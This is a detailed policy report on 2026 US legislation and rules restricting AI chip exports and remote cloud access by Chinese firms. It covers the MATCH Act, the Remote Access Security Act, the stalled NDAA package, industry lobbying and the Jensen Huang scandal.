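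### The Dutch and Japanese governments

The Dutch government objected mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company could sell. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma discussed the bill in Washington in June and came away irritated, according to NL Times (*Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). By November 18, the government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

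He also complained about inconsistency. Huxiu reports that the Dutch criticized Washington for restricting its allies' sales while letting powerful American AI chips go to China. This is a fair criticism of the administration, which approved H200 sales to China. It applies less to the bill's sponsors, several of whom had also tried to restrict chips. Schumer, for example, had cosponsored the GAIN AI Act.

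The campaign intensified as Congress neared a decision on the defense bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voiced serious concerns on November 30, the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). On December 2, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" beside French President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that week that the bill would undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). By December 5, Jetten had announced his own appeal to Congress.

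The Dutch had adopted their own export controls in 2023 and extended them in 2024, so they were not against controls as such. This makes their objection more credible than if they were only defending ASML's sales. But the bill's sponsors could point out that the Dutch government had accepted the case for controls and, after years of talks, still allowed ASML to service machines in China. According to Huxiu, the Dutch cabinet planned to ask the United States not to enforce the law if it passed.

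The Japanese government's position is harder to establish. The bill would give Japan the same deadline as the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon could lose Chinese business. The committee's text would spare Tokyo Electron the automatic countrywide control on cryogenic etchers, but the company would still have to stop selling to the Chinese factories on the American list.

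## 2026: the Remote Access Security Act and rented computing power

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting access over the internet to chips in a data center abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would give the Commerce Department clear authority to control such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November. On November 19, Commerce began restricting large rentals under its existing powers, although it had earlier issued opinions that the export rules did not cover cloud computing.

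### Why renting a chip is not an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over three activities. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

These categories work well for sales. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, cannot avoid them by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, because subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license wherever they are. BIS confirmed this in guidance from May 31, 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

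However, a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips without a license until November 2026. ByteDance could then rent them. Its engineers would send code and data to Malaysia over the internet and get the results back the same way. The chips would stay in the same building and belong to the same owner, so nobody would have exported anything to ByteDance.

BIS itself long took this view. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

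The 2018 law leaves some room for the opposite view. If ByteDance rents an entire cluster for several years, BIS could argue that ByteDance has become the end user and that an in-country transfer has taken place. But the law doesn't mention access over a network, and a court might ask why BIS had read its powers differently for so long. The bill's supporters may also have made that argument harder to defend. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, tells the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items".

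BIS has clearer authority to restrict remote access when it attaches conditions to a license for the chip itself. Its January rule on the H200, published in the Federal Register, requires Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS can impose such conditions only where a company needs a license to buy the chip.

### What Chinese companies rent

The total is not publicly known, but individual deals involve thousands of chips. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 36,000 B200s, one of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, in Malaysia. The project would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani's existing hardware was worth about $100 million.

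It was unclear who would pay for the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. If ByteDance was paying, renting the chips would differ little in practice from owning them. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal as long as the cluster complied with export controls. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

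The British cloud company Nscale has several Chinese customers. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reported that Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, had used the chips at Nscale's data center in Norway. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. On December 1, 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* relayed a Financial Times report that Tencent was also a customer and was to use 6,000 GB300s, a newer type of Blackwell chip, in Indonesia.

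The Aolani project and the two Nscale deals involve about 44,000 Blackwell chips in total, with roughly the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s. Rental could still be catching up with smuggling, since these are only the deals that reporters found, but the reports do not show how many of the chips were already running.

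Other evidence is less specific. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling, also rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models. A White House official then accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's best chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

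A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies get computing power abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). They were drawing up one list of countries with black markets in chips and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, even though this was legal.

In November, Chinese companies hurried to rent more computing power. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story from November 12, cites three unnamed people who said the companies feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang would help the Remote Access Security Act pass. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving chips abroad, and some companies had already contacted data center operators. Smaller AI developers were considering the same. The story gives no quantities and mentions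 no signed contracts, so it is better evidence of what Chinese companies expected from Congress than of how much they rented.

### What the bill would let Commerce do

The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it, would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 law covers. A case would have to meet several conditions:

- A foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
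- The user is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
- The secretary of commerce has determined that the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

Commerce could then require a license for the access, as it does for an export, and penalize customers who broke the rules and companies that rented to them. Because the definition includes negligence, a cloud company might face a civil penalty for failing to check who its customer was. In criminal cases, prosecutors would still have to show that a violation was willful, as the 2018 law requires.

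The definition covers controlled software and other technology as well as chips, and it applies whether the chips are in Virginia or Malaysia. The bill covers any foreign person if Commerce considers their use of an item a serious risk. It does not list specific countries, although Michael Baumgartner, the sponsor of the MATCH Act, told the House that it concerned users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

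The bill leaves nearly everything else to later regulations, including which chips or customers would need a license, how much computing power a customer could rent without one, what checks a cloud company would have to make, and whether BIS should usually approve or deny applications. It permits Commerce to issue rules but does not require any, and it sets no deadline, although Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said during the debate that the bill "demands that the administration act". An administration that wanted Chinese companies to keep renting American chips could leave the new power unused.

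Commerce would have to tell the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees about planned rules, including the risk each rule addressed and its likely effect on the economy. The bill would not give the committees power to block a rule.

### The bill in the House and Senate

Lawler first introduced the proposal in April 2024 as H.R. 8152. It passed the House and went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*, but it expired when that Congress ended. He reintroduced it on April 7, 2025, with three Republicans and two Democrats as original cosponsors, according to U.S. Congress' *H.R. 2683* (2025).

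The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new bill 51 to 0. The full House then passed it under a procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill received 369 votes, far more than it needed, and no one spoke against it. Amo's argument for it was partly a criticism of Trump, who had rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule without replacing its limits on remote access. Republicans presented the bill as a way to close a loophole.

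This was stronger evidence of support than the other chip bills had, because the full House had voted on it as a standalone bill. H.R. 2683 also needed to pass the Senate, where it went to the Banking Committee, as its predecessor had. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists a Senate companion. In June, Lawler submitted the same proposal as an amendment to the House defense bill, and the House Rules Committee published the text.

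The July amendment to the Senate defense bill contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, but not the Remote Access Security Act. After the Huang scandal, lawmakers pressed for all four bills, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The package that later came out of the negotiations included remote access language from Senator Dave McCormick.

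### The rule Commerce issued without the bill

Earlier in 2026, Commerce had shelved a draft rule to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, Stanciuc reported in August. The administration changed course after the scandal. BIS filed a rule on November 16 and put it into effect three days later. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

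The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the rental of computing power mainly through the supply of chips. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. A data center that already has the chips needs a license before renting out that much computing power to such customers. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media.

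"Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach that level. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have roughly 100 times that much, and its chips in Norway about six times.

Data centers already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, a more lenient policy than the one for selling top Blackwells to China, where it presumes denial.

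The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

| | Remote Access Security Act | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Remote access, if Commerce decides to require one | Supplying chips for large rentals to covered customers, or starting such rentals with chips already abroad |
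| Customers covered | Any foreign person | Companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, and their subsidiaries |
| Minimum amount of computing power | Left to Commerce | Total processing performance above 12 million |
| Rental of chips in the United States | Yes | Apparently not |
| Who could repeal it | Congress | BIS |

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", but Morrison Foerster considers some of its statements about earlier rentals "contestable". The bill would settle much of this dispute, because BIS would no longer have to treat a rental as a kind of transfer. Even if the bill passed, a later administration could still withdraw the November rule.

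### Objections and replies

Stanciuc expected Nvidia and other chip companies to fight any limit on foreign data centers, even if the Senate passed the bill. The cost to cloud companies would depend on the regulations, and the November rule gives some idea of what they might require. Under that rule, cloud companies have to find out who owns their large customers, directly or through other companies, and add up the computing power those customers use across linked data centers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A high threshold spares small customers most of this scrutiny, but the bill does not require the regulations to include one.

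The November rule also had side effects. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that chip sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. The rule allows small rentals and exempts recommender systems, so the sellers were going further than it required, presumably to avoid judging each customer themselves.

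Nvidia had tightened its own terms before the rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Nscale would have failed that test in 2025 if Nvidia had counted Spring as Chinese.

Another objection is that customers would leave American cloud companies for foreign ones. Chinese customers would gain little by switching, because the bill's controls apply to the chip regardless of which company rents it out. ByteDance would face the same restriction at a Malaysian company as at Microsoft if both used Nvidia chips. It could avoid the restriction by renting Huawei chips, but those were scarce. The concern is more serious for customers in friendly countries, because the bill covers every foreign person. A bank in Brazil, for example, might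 worry about relying on chips that Commerce could later restrict.

There is also a case for allowing rental. If Commerce objects to how a Chinese company uses rented chips in Malaysia, it can press the owner to cut off access, whereas it has little control over an H200 in Shanghai. Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, gave the supporters' answer: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Rented chips can train a powerful AI model just as purchased ones can, and the customer keeps the model after losing access to the chips.

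The hardest problem is identifying the real customer. Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not name ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. A less visible company could rent chips and pass the access on to a Chinese developer. Large clusters are harder to hide, since few unknown companies can pay for thousands of Blackwells. A Chinese developer could instead rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected data centers and stay below BIS's limit at every one. This arrangement would work poorly for training a large model, because training needs fast connections between chips, but it would work well for running a finished one.

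## July to October 2026: three bills join a Senate defense bill that stalls

In mid-July 2026, Roger Wicker, the Senate Armed Services chairman, planned to use his manager's amendment to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to S. 4784, the Senate defense bill. He never got to offer it because on July 14 Senate Democrats, including sponsors of the chip bills, blocked the Senate from taking up the defense bill. They objected to the Iran war and the size of the budget. The House passed its own version on July 22 without the three measures. That left the decision to the leaders who would negotiate the final text, and supporters and opponents of the measures spent August and September lobbying Congress and the White House.

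### How the bills got into the package

Twenty-two researchers and advocates from organizations such as the Hudson Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Council on Foreign Relations wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers on June 17, with copies to Wicker and Mike Rogers. Their letter, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), asked for five measures: the three bills, the Remote Access Security Act, and H.R. 8283, a bill on "distillation attacks", in which someone sends an American AI model huge numbers of queries and uses the answers to copy its abilities. The signers wanted penalties that would outweigh the attackers' gains.

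Wicker's package included three of the five bills. It left out the Remote Access Security Act, the only one of the five that the full House had passed.

Banks announced on July 14 that he had "secured" the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defense bill. But a news item from the next day, which his office reposted as Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), reported that the fate of the Senate defense bill was uncertain. Citing multiple sources, it said the manager's amendment "will include" the three bills, and it described their inclusion as a sign of broad support among senior senators. It was still unclear whether Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman, would consent, and the question came up again in December.

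The July version of the AI OVERWATCH Act was milder than the bill Banks and Warren introduced in April. It would ban sales of top Blackwells and similar chips to China for 18 months, which the news item described as a cut from two years. The April ban had no end date, so "two years" probably refers to the 24 months during which BIS could not have changed the bill's thresholds. If the 18 months had started in December 2026, the ban would have expired in June 2028, about seven months before the end of Trump's term.

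The conditions for selling weaker chips, such as the H200, also seem to have changed. According to a summary from Senator Jim Banks's office, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale would not hurt the US chip supply or divert factory capacity, break existing rules on who may use the chips and for what, or help unauthorized people use them remotely. These conditions resemble those in the January H200 rule. The summary does not mention the April bill's requirement that a sale not reduce the US lead in total computing power, which would have been much harder for an administration to certify honestly.

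The package's version of the MATCH Act, by contrast, was stronger than the one the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supported the bills. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) identified the package's version as Ricketts's Senate bill. As introduced, that bill gave allies less time than the House committee's text did, though Wicker's staff may have changed the terms.

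It is less clear whether the White House supported the bills. Axios reported that they entered the package "following White House technical assistance", but in late August Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, wrote that the White House opposed them. Both reports could be accurate. Technical assistance means that officials comment on a draft and point out problems, and agencies do this for bills they dislike as well as for those they support. The assistance may explain why the July version of the AI OVERWATCH Act was closer to existing policy.

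### The July 14 vote

Wicker could not offer his package until the Senate took up S. 4784, and the July 14 cloture vote on taking it up failed. U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) lists 50 senators in favor, all Republicans, and 46 against, with four not voting. Even with all 53 Republicans in favor, cloture would have needed seven more votes. The Senate therefore never debated or voted on the manager's amendment. Later descriptions of the chip bills as part of the Senate's defense bill are wrong unless they refer to the planned package.

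Warren, who had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act with Banks, voted no. So did Schumer and Andy Kim, who had introduced the MATCH Act with Ricketts and Jim Risch. Their Republican partners on the bills voted yes, as did Tom Cotton, who sponsored the Chip Security Act.

The Democrats' reasons were unrelated to chips. The day before the vote, Trump had announced that the war with Iran had started again. His administration claimed that the restart gave it another 60 days to fight without authorization from Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran War, budget topline*. Trump had continued the war after Congress approved a resolution in June to end it. The resolution did not need his signature.

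Tammy Duckworth of Illinois said she would oppose the defense bill unless it included her amendment, which would have barred spending money authorized by the bill on the war. Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, had voted for the bill in committee. He now wanted a debate on the war first, and he wanted the administration to disclose what the war was costing.

King also objected to the budget. He said Congress had generally raised defense and domestic spending by similar amounts, but the proposed increase for defense was four times as large. The bill would authorize about $1.14 trillion, and the Pentagon had requested another $350 billion through a separate process that Democrats could not block. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wanted the parties to agree on total spending before the Senate took up the bill. He expected that once they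 agreed, Congress could "revive quickly" a bill of this kind.

Reed's comment helps explain why supporters of the chip bills were willing to vote no. Blocking the bill in July gave Democrats leverage over the war and did little immediate harm to the chip measures, because the negotiators could still use text from Wicker's package.

Majority Leader John Thune was the only Republican to vote no, probably as a procedural step, though the official record doesn't include his reason. Under Senate rules, only a senator on the winning side can ask for another vote on the same question, so majority leaders often switch to no when they expect to lose.

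Thune did not oppose the bill. In a floor speech the next day (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune on NDAA*, 2026), he accused Democrats of voting against a military pay raise, shipbuilding and defenses against drones. He said they had also voted against 38 of their own amendments, presumably the Democratic proposals in Wicker's package. He told them the defense bill was "not an Iran funding supplemental".

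Thune was right that the bill would not pay for the war. The administration had separately requested $67 billion, mostly for that purpose. But Congress can use an NDAA to restrict what the military does, as Duckworth's amendment would have done, so Democrats had a reason to press for limits in this bill.

Wicker blamed Schumer for the outcome and called his efforts to block the bill a "new low". On July 20, Schumer announced that he would force more votes on ending the war, according to MS NOW's *Democrats turn annual defense bill into a vote on Trump’s Iran war* (2026), and Senate Democrats warned that they would keep blocking the defense bill until Republicans agreed to legal limits on the conflict.

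### What the House passed

House leaders also struggled to bring up the defense bill, mostly because of members of their own party. On June 30, 14 Republicans joined Democrats to defeat the resolution that would have opened debate on H.R. 8800. The vote was 198 to 224, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). The 14 Republicans disagreed with how leaders planned to combine the bill with the SAVE America Act, the voter eligibility measure. A second resolution, which also attached the voter measure, passed 214 to 211 on July 21.

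The next day the House passed the bill 216 to 212, with 209 Republicans, six Democrats and one independent in favor. As in the Senate, Democrats treated the vote as a judgment on the war. Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat and Army veteran, told MS NOW that control over money was "to some degree our last leverage point". Asked about the defense bill, Gregory Meeks, who had cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, said the war had not left Americans or their allies better off.

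The House bill contained none of the four main chip measures. In June, Mast, Huizenga, Baumgartner and Lawler had each asked the Rules Committee to allow a floor vote on adding one of them. None appears in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists the floor amendments. The text that the Armed Services Committee sent to the House evidently lacked them too, since their sponsors were trying to add them.

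The Rules Committee did allow amendments from three of the four sponsors on other subjects. Mast could offer one on pay for unused leave, Huizenga one on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, and Baumgartner one that added $5 million for research on materials used in munitions. The two floor amendments closest to chip export controls covered the Pentagon's own supplies and would not have affected what Nvidia could sell to China. One required an inventory of the older chips in major weapons and a plan to stop relying on single foreign suppliers. The other banned the purchase of certain Chinese chips made from silicon carbide, a material used mainly in power electronics.

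The committee did not explain in the resolution why it left out the chip bills. House leaders have great influence over the Rules Committee, and in 2025 the White House lobbied Majority Leader Steve Scalise against the GAIN AI Act, but that is not evidence of a similar request in 2026. As a result of the omission, House members never voted on these provisions as part of the defense bill. Negotiators who wanted them would have to take them from Wicker's package or from the standalone bills.

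### Lobbying over a package with no vote

The Senate returned from its summer recess on September 14, but Democrats still opposed taking up the defense bill, and by September 23 it was stuck until after the November elections. Staff and lobbyists still treated Wicker's package as a possible source of text for the final law. For example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent to the Big Four in early October, endorsed language on organized retail crime in the manager's amendment, which the Senate had also not adopted.

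Conservative supporters of the chip bills focused on House leaders. On August 27, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Scalise and asked them to make sure the final defense bill included all three measures. They pointed out that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved each one by a wide margin.

The letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, argued that advanced computing power was critical to intelligence, cyberwarfare and weapons, and that the United States should not trade away the economic advantages it offered. The letter also quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. This gave Johnson and Scalise a way to present the bills as the president's own policy, which would have made the bills easier for them to support.

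The technology industry answered within days, although not to the conservative groups directly. On September 3, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, led a letter asking Congress to keep all three bills out of the NDAA. The groups argued that the bills would weaken America's position in world markets, and they had a specific complaint about each one:

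- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** They called 18 months "an eternity". Axios described the 18 months as a review period for export licenses, but in the July version it was the length of the ban on the most advanced chips.
- **Chip Security Act:** They argued that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology was harmful, because foreign customers would conclude that they could not trust American products.
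- **MATCH Act:** They argued that it would damage US diplomacy, since it threatened allies with American controls on their own companies.

The complaint about the AI OVERWATCH Act has some merit, because chips improve quickly and a fixed limit could come to cover products that are no longer near the leading edge. But the limit would have expired after 18 months, and major generations of Nvidia chips have usually been about two years apart, so it would probably still have applied mainly to powerful hardware at the end. Supporters also wanted to keep China behind for as long as possible, so for them a long ban was an advantage.

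The argument about trust is harder to assess because it concerns how foreign customers would see the law, whatever the tracking system actually did. Cotton had predicted the opposite, that better tracking would open more markets to American chips.

The Dutch government's objections showed that the drawback industry saw in the MATCH Act was real. The bill put talks with allies first, but the two sides disagreed about whether a deadline would help or hurt those talks.

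### Anthropic leaves the trade association

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, supported all three bills. Axios reported on September 8 that the company had quit ITI over the letter. An ITI spokesperson confirmed that this was the reason and called opposition to the bills "the broad consensus position" of the group's members.

The departure gave the bills' sponsors an example of an American AI company that did not think the restrictions would hurt American AI. The example is limited evidence because Anthropic buys computing power and does not sell chips, so it would lose little from a ban on chip sales to China and could gain if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. But commercial interest does not fully explain why Anthropic left ITI, since OpenAI also builds models and competes with Chinese developers, and it remained a member. Anthropic had also disagreed with OpenAI and Google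 on AI safety legislation, and it was the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Nvidia and AMD turn to the White House

Nvidia and AMD also lobbied separately from ITI. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) cites a September 29 Politico report that the two companies had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce Department officials to get the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the restrictions. According to Mills, their targets included the AI OVERWATCH Act and changes to the Chip Security Act.

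This approach had a precedent in the defeat of the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia also had access to Trump and to Johnson, who as speaker would have a large say in the final defense bill. Jensen Huang was due to join both men at the White House on September 29 for a meeting on AI. It is not known whether they discussed the chip provisions.

Nvidia and AMD again argued that broad restrictions would push China to build its own chips faster, but China was already moving away from Nvidia. The research firm Bernstein projected that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to around 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50 percent. Mills attributed the change to both American controls and Beijing's decision to favor domestic suppliers.

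Commerce had granted licenses for the H200 in May, but Nvidia said they had drawn little interest. In the second quarter, H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Roll Call reported. If Chinese buyers did not want the H200, rules on selling it would cost Nvidia little. The company had more to lose from the ban on newer chips, which Chinese customers were still trying to rent or smuggle. Putting that ban in law would prevent Trump from later letting Nvidia sell them.

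### Beijing's protest

China's government objected almost as soon as the package became public. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, acknowledged that the NDAA was a domestic American bill but said Beijing rejected "inserting negative content about China" into it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the statement on July 17. Liu argued that markets and companies had shaped global supply chains and that "arbitrary disruption" served no one's interest. He told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling" Chinese companies.

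The statement fits the MATCH Act better than the other two bills, because Chinese factories could not yet replace foreign chipmaking equipment. Beijing had itself discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips, which weakens its claim to defend companies' free choice of suppliers. But in late September the Chinese industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia workstation processor. The request suggests that Beijing wanted to control how much its companies relied on American chips but still expected them to buy some.

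### Xi's visit and the call for votes

Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in the week of September 21, and Huang and AMD chief executive Lisa Su attended the state dinner. Democrats worried that Trump would offer looser export controls as part of a deal. On September 22, Warren asked Trump in a letter to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

The next day she, Schumer and Kim held a press conference to demand votes on the chip bills. Schumer said Trump "must draw a hard line" and could act that day to keep advanced AI technology from China. He called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren said Congress should set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China that include technology executives. She said Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table".

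All three senators had voted in July against taking up the bill that was supposed to carry these measures. Republicans had agreed to put the measures in the package, and the Senate might have adopted them that month if Democrats had allowed debate. Thune could have scheduled separate votes on the chip bills, which did not depend on the Iran war or the Pentagon's budget. Those votes would have taken floor time and forced Republicans to choose publicly, during Xi's visit, between the bills and Trump's policy.

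White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the same Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while the Biden administration let critical technologies go abroad. He claimed that the Trump administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". The Biden administration did allow Nvidia to sell some chips to China, but it also created the AI chip controls that Trump later loosened for the H200. In the remarks Roll Call quoted, Desai did not say whether Trump wanted the three bills in the defense bill.

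## November 2026: the Huang scandal and the response in Congress

The defense bill was still stalled at the time of the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. By then a scandal was growing at Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from the chip bills. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair, reportedly with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for Beijing, and resigned as chief executive on November 12. That day House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limits on chip exports to China. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the export of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, after President Trump vouched for him.

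### Huang's resignation and return

Alice Huang, the businesswoman in the reports, is a Chinese citizen who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of helping China get restricted chips. She is not related to Jensen Huang. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026) cites an October *New York Times* report that, according to US intelligence, China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to collect intelligence on him. The alleged operation sought information about American AI chips and possibly a way to make Nvidia push for China to have greater access to them.

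Three Republican committee chairmen wrote to Huang on November 4: Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the CCP and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. They wanted a reply by November 11 and a closed-door briefing on November 18, according to EconoTimes' *House Chairs Ask Nvidia CEO to Brief Them* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) adds that they brought up Nvidia's defenses against espionage.

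On November 8, Huang told employees in a letter that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He did not name the woman. The *Times* reported that he had told Nvidia's board about a relationship with an executive whom US intelligence had linked to Chinese intelligence. The board opened an independent investigation but said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or company secrets.

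Huang resigned four days later, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. That evening the three chairmen sent a second request to Huang (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026). This time they also wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

Huang soon offered to come back. The board's new chair refused, according to a headline that accompanied Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) on November 18. Five days later, the board reinstated him. According to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026), Trump had intervened and assured the board that Huang was no risk to national security. The quick reversal suggests that Trump's assurance was decisive.

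### What is known and what is suspected

Huang has admitted the affair, and photographs show him with Alice Huang in Taipei in 2024 and 2025. The spying allegation rests on newspaper reports of a US intelligence finding. China denies the allegation and calls it a smear against the country. According to Scribner's *What we know about the mystery woman* (2026), it is unclear what she told Beijing or whether she learned anything from Huang.

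No public evidence shows that Huang knew of her alleged role or knowingly acted for China. Mollman cautions that the order of events does not prove she influenced his views. Huang had a commercial reason for those views, since Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars in China.

Huang's lobbying matters more to the chip bills than the affair does. He helped persuade Trump to allow H200 sales to China and pushed for permission to sell stronger chips there. According to Mollman, Trump considered letting Nvidia sell Blackwells to China before backing away. The argument for banning such sales by law does not depend on whether a spy was involved.

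### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese video game company. It changed its name in March 2023, when Alice Huang became managing director, and joined an Nvidia partnership program later that year. She resigned in November 2023 after another company bought Megaspeed, but employees told the *Wall Street Journal* that she kept running it. A sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records that the *Times* cited.

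The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024. One of its officials visited a data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which raised doubts about whether Megaspeed was installing it there. In August 2025 Teter contacted the investigators and said Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. This worried some investigators because they had not ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject. Kessler later told his staff to handle the case "strictly by the book" and did not order them to give Nvidia information. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. The chairmen wanted to question Teter and Kessler as well as Huang because of these reports.

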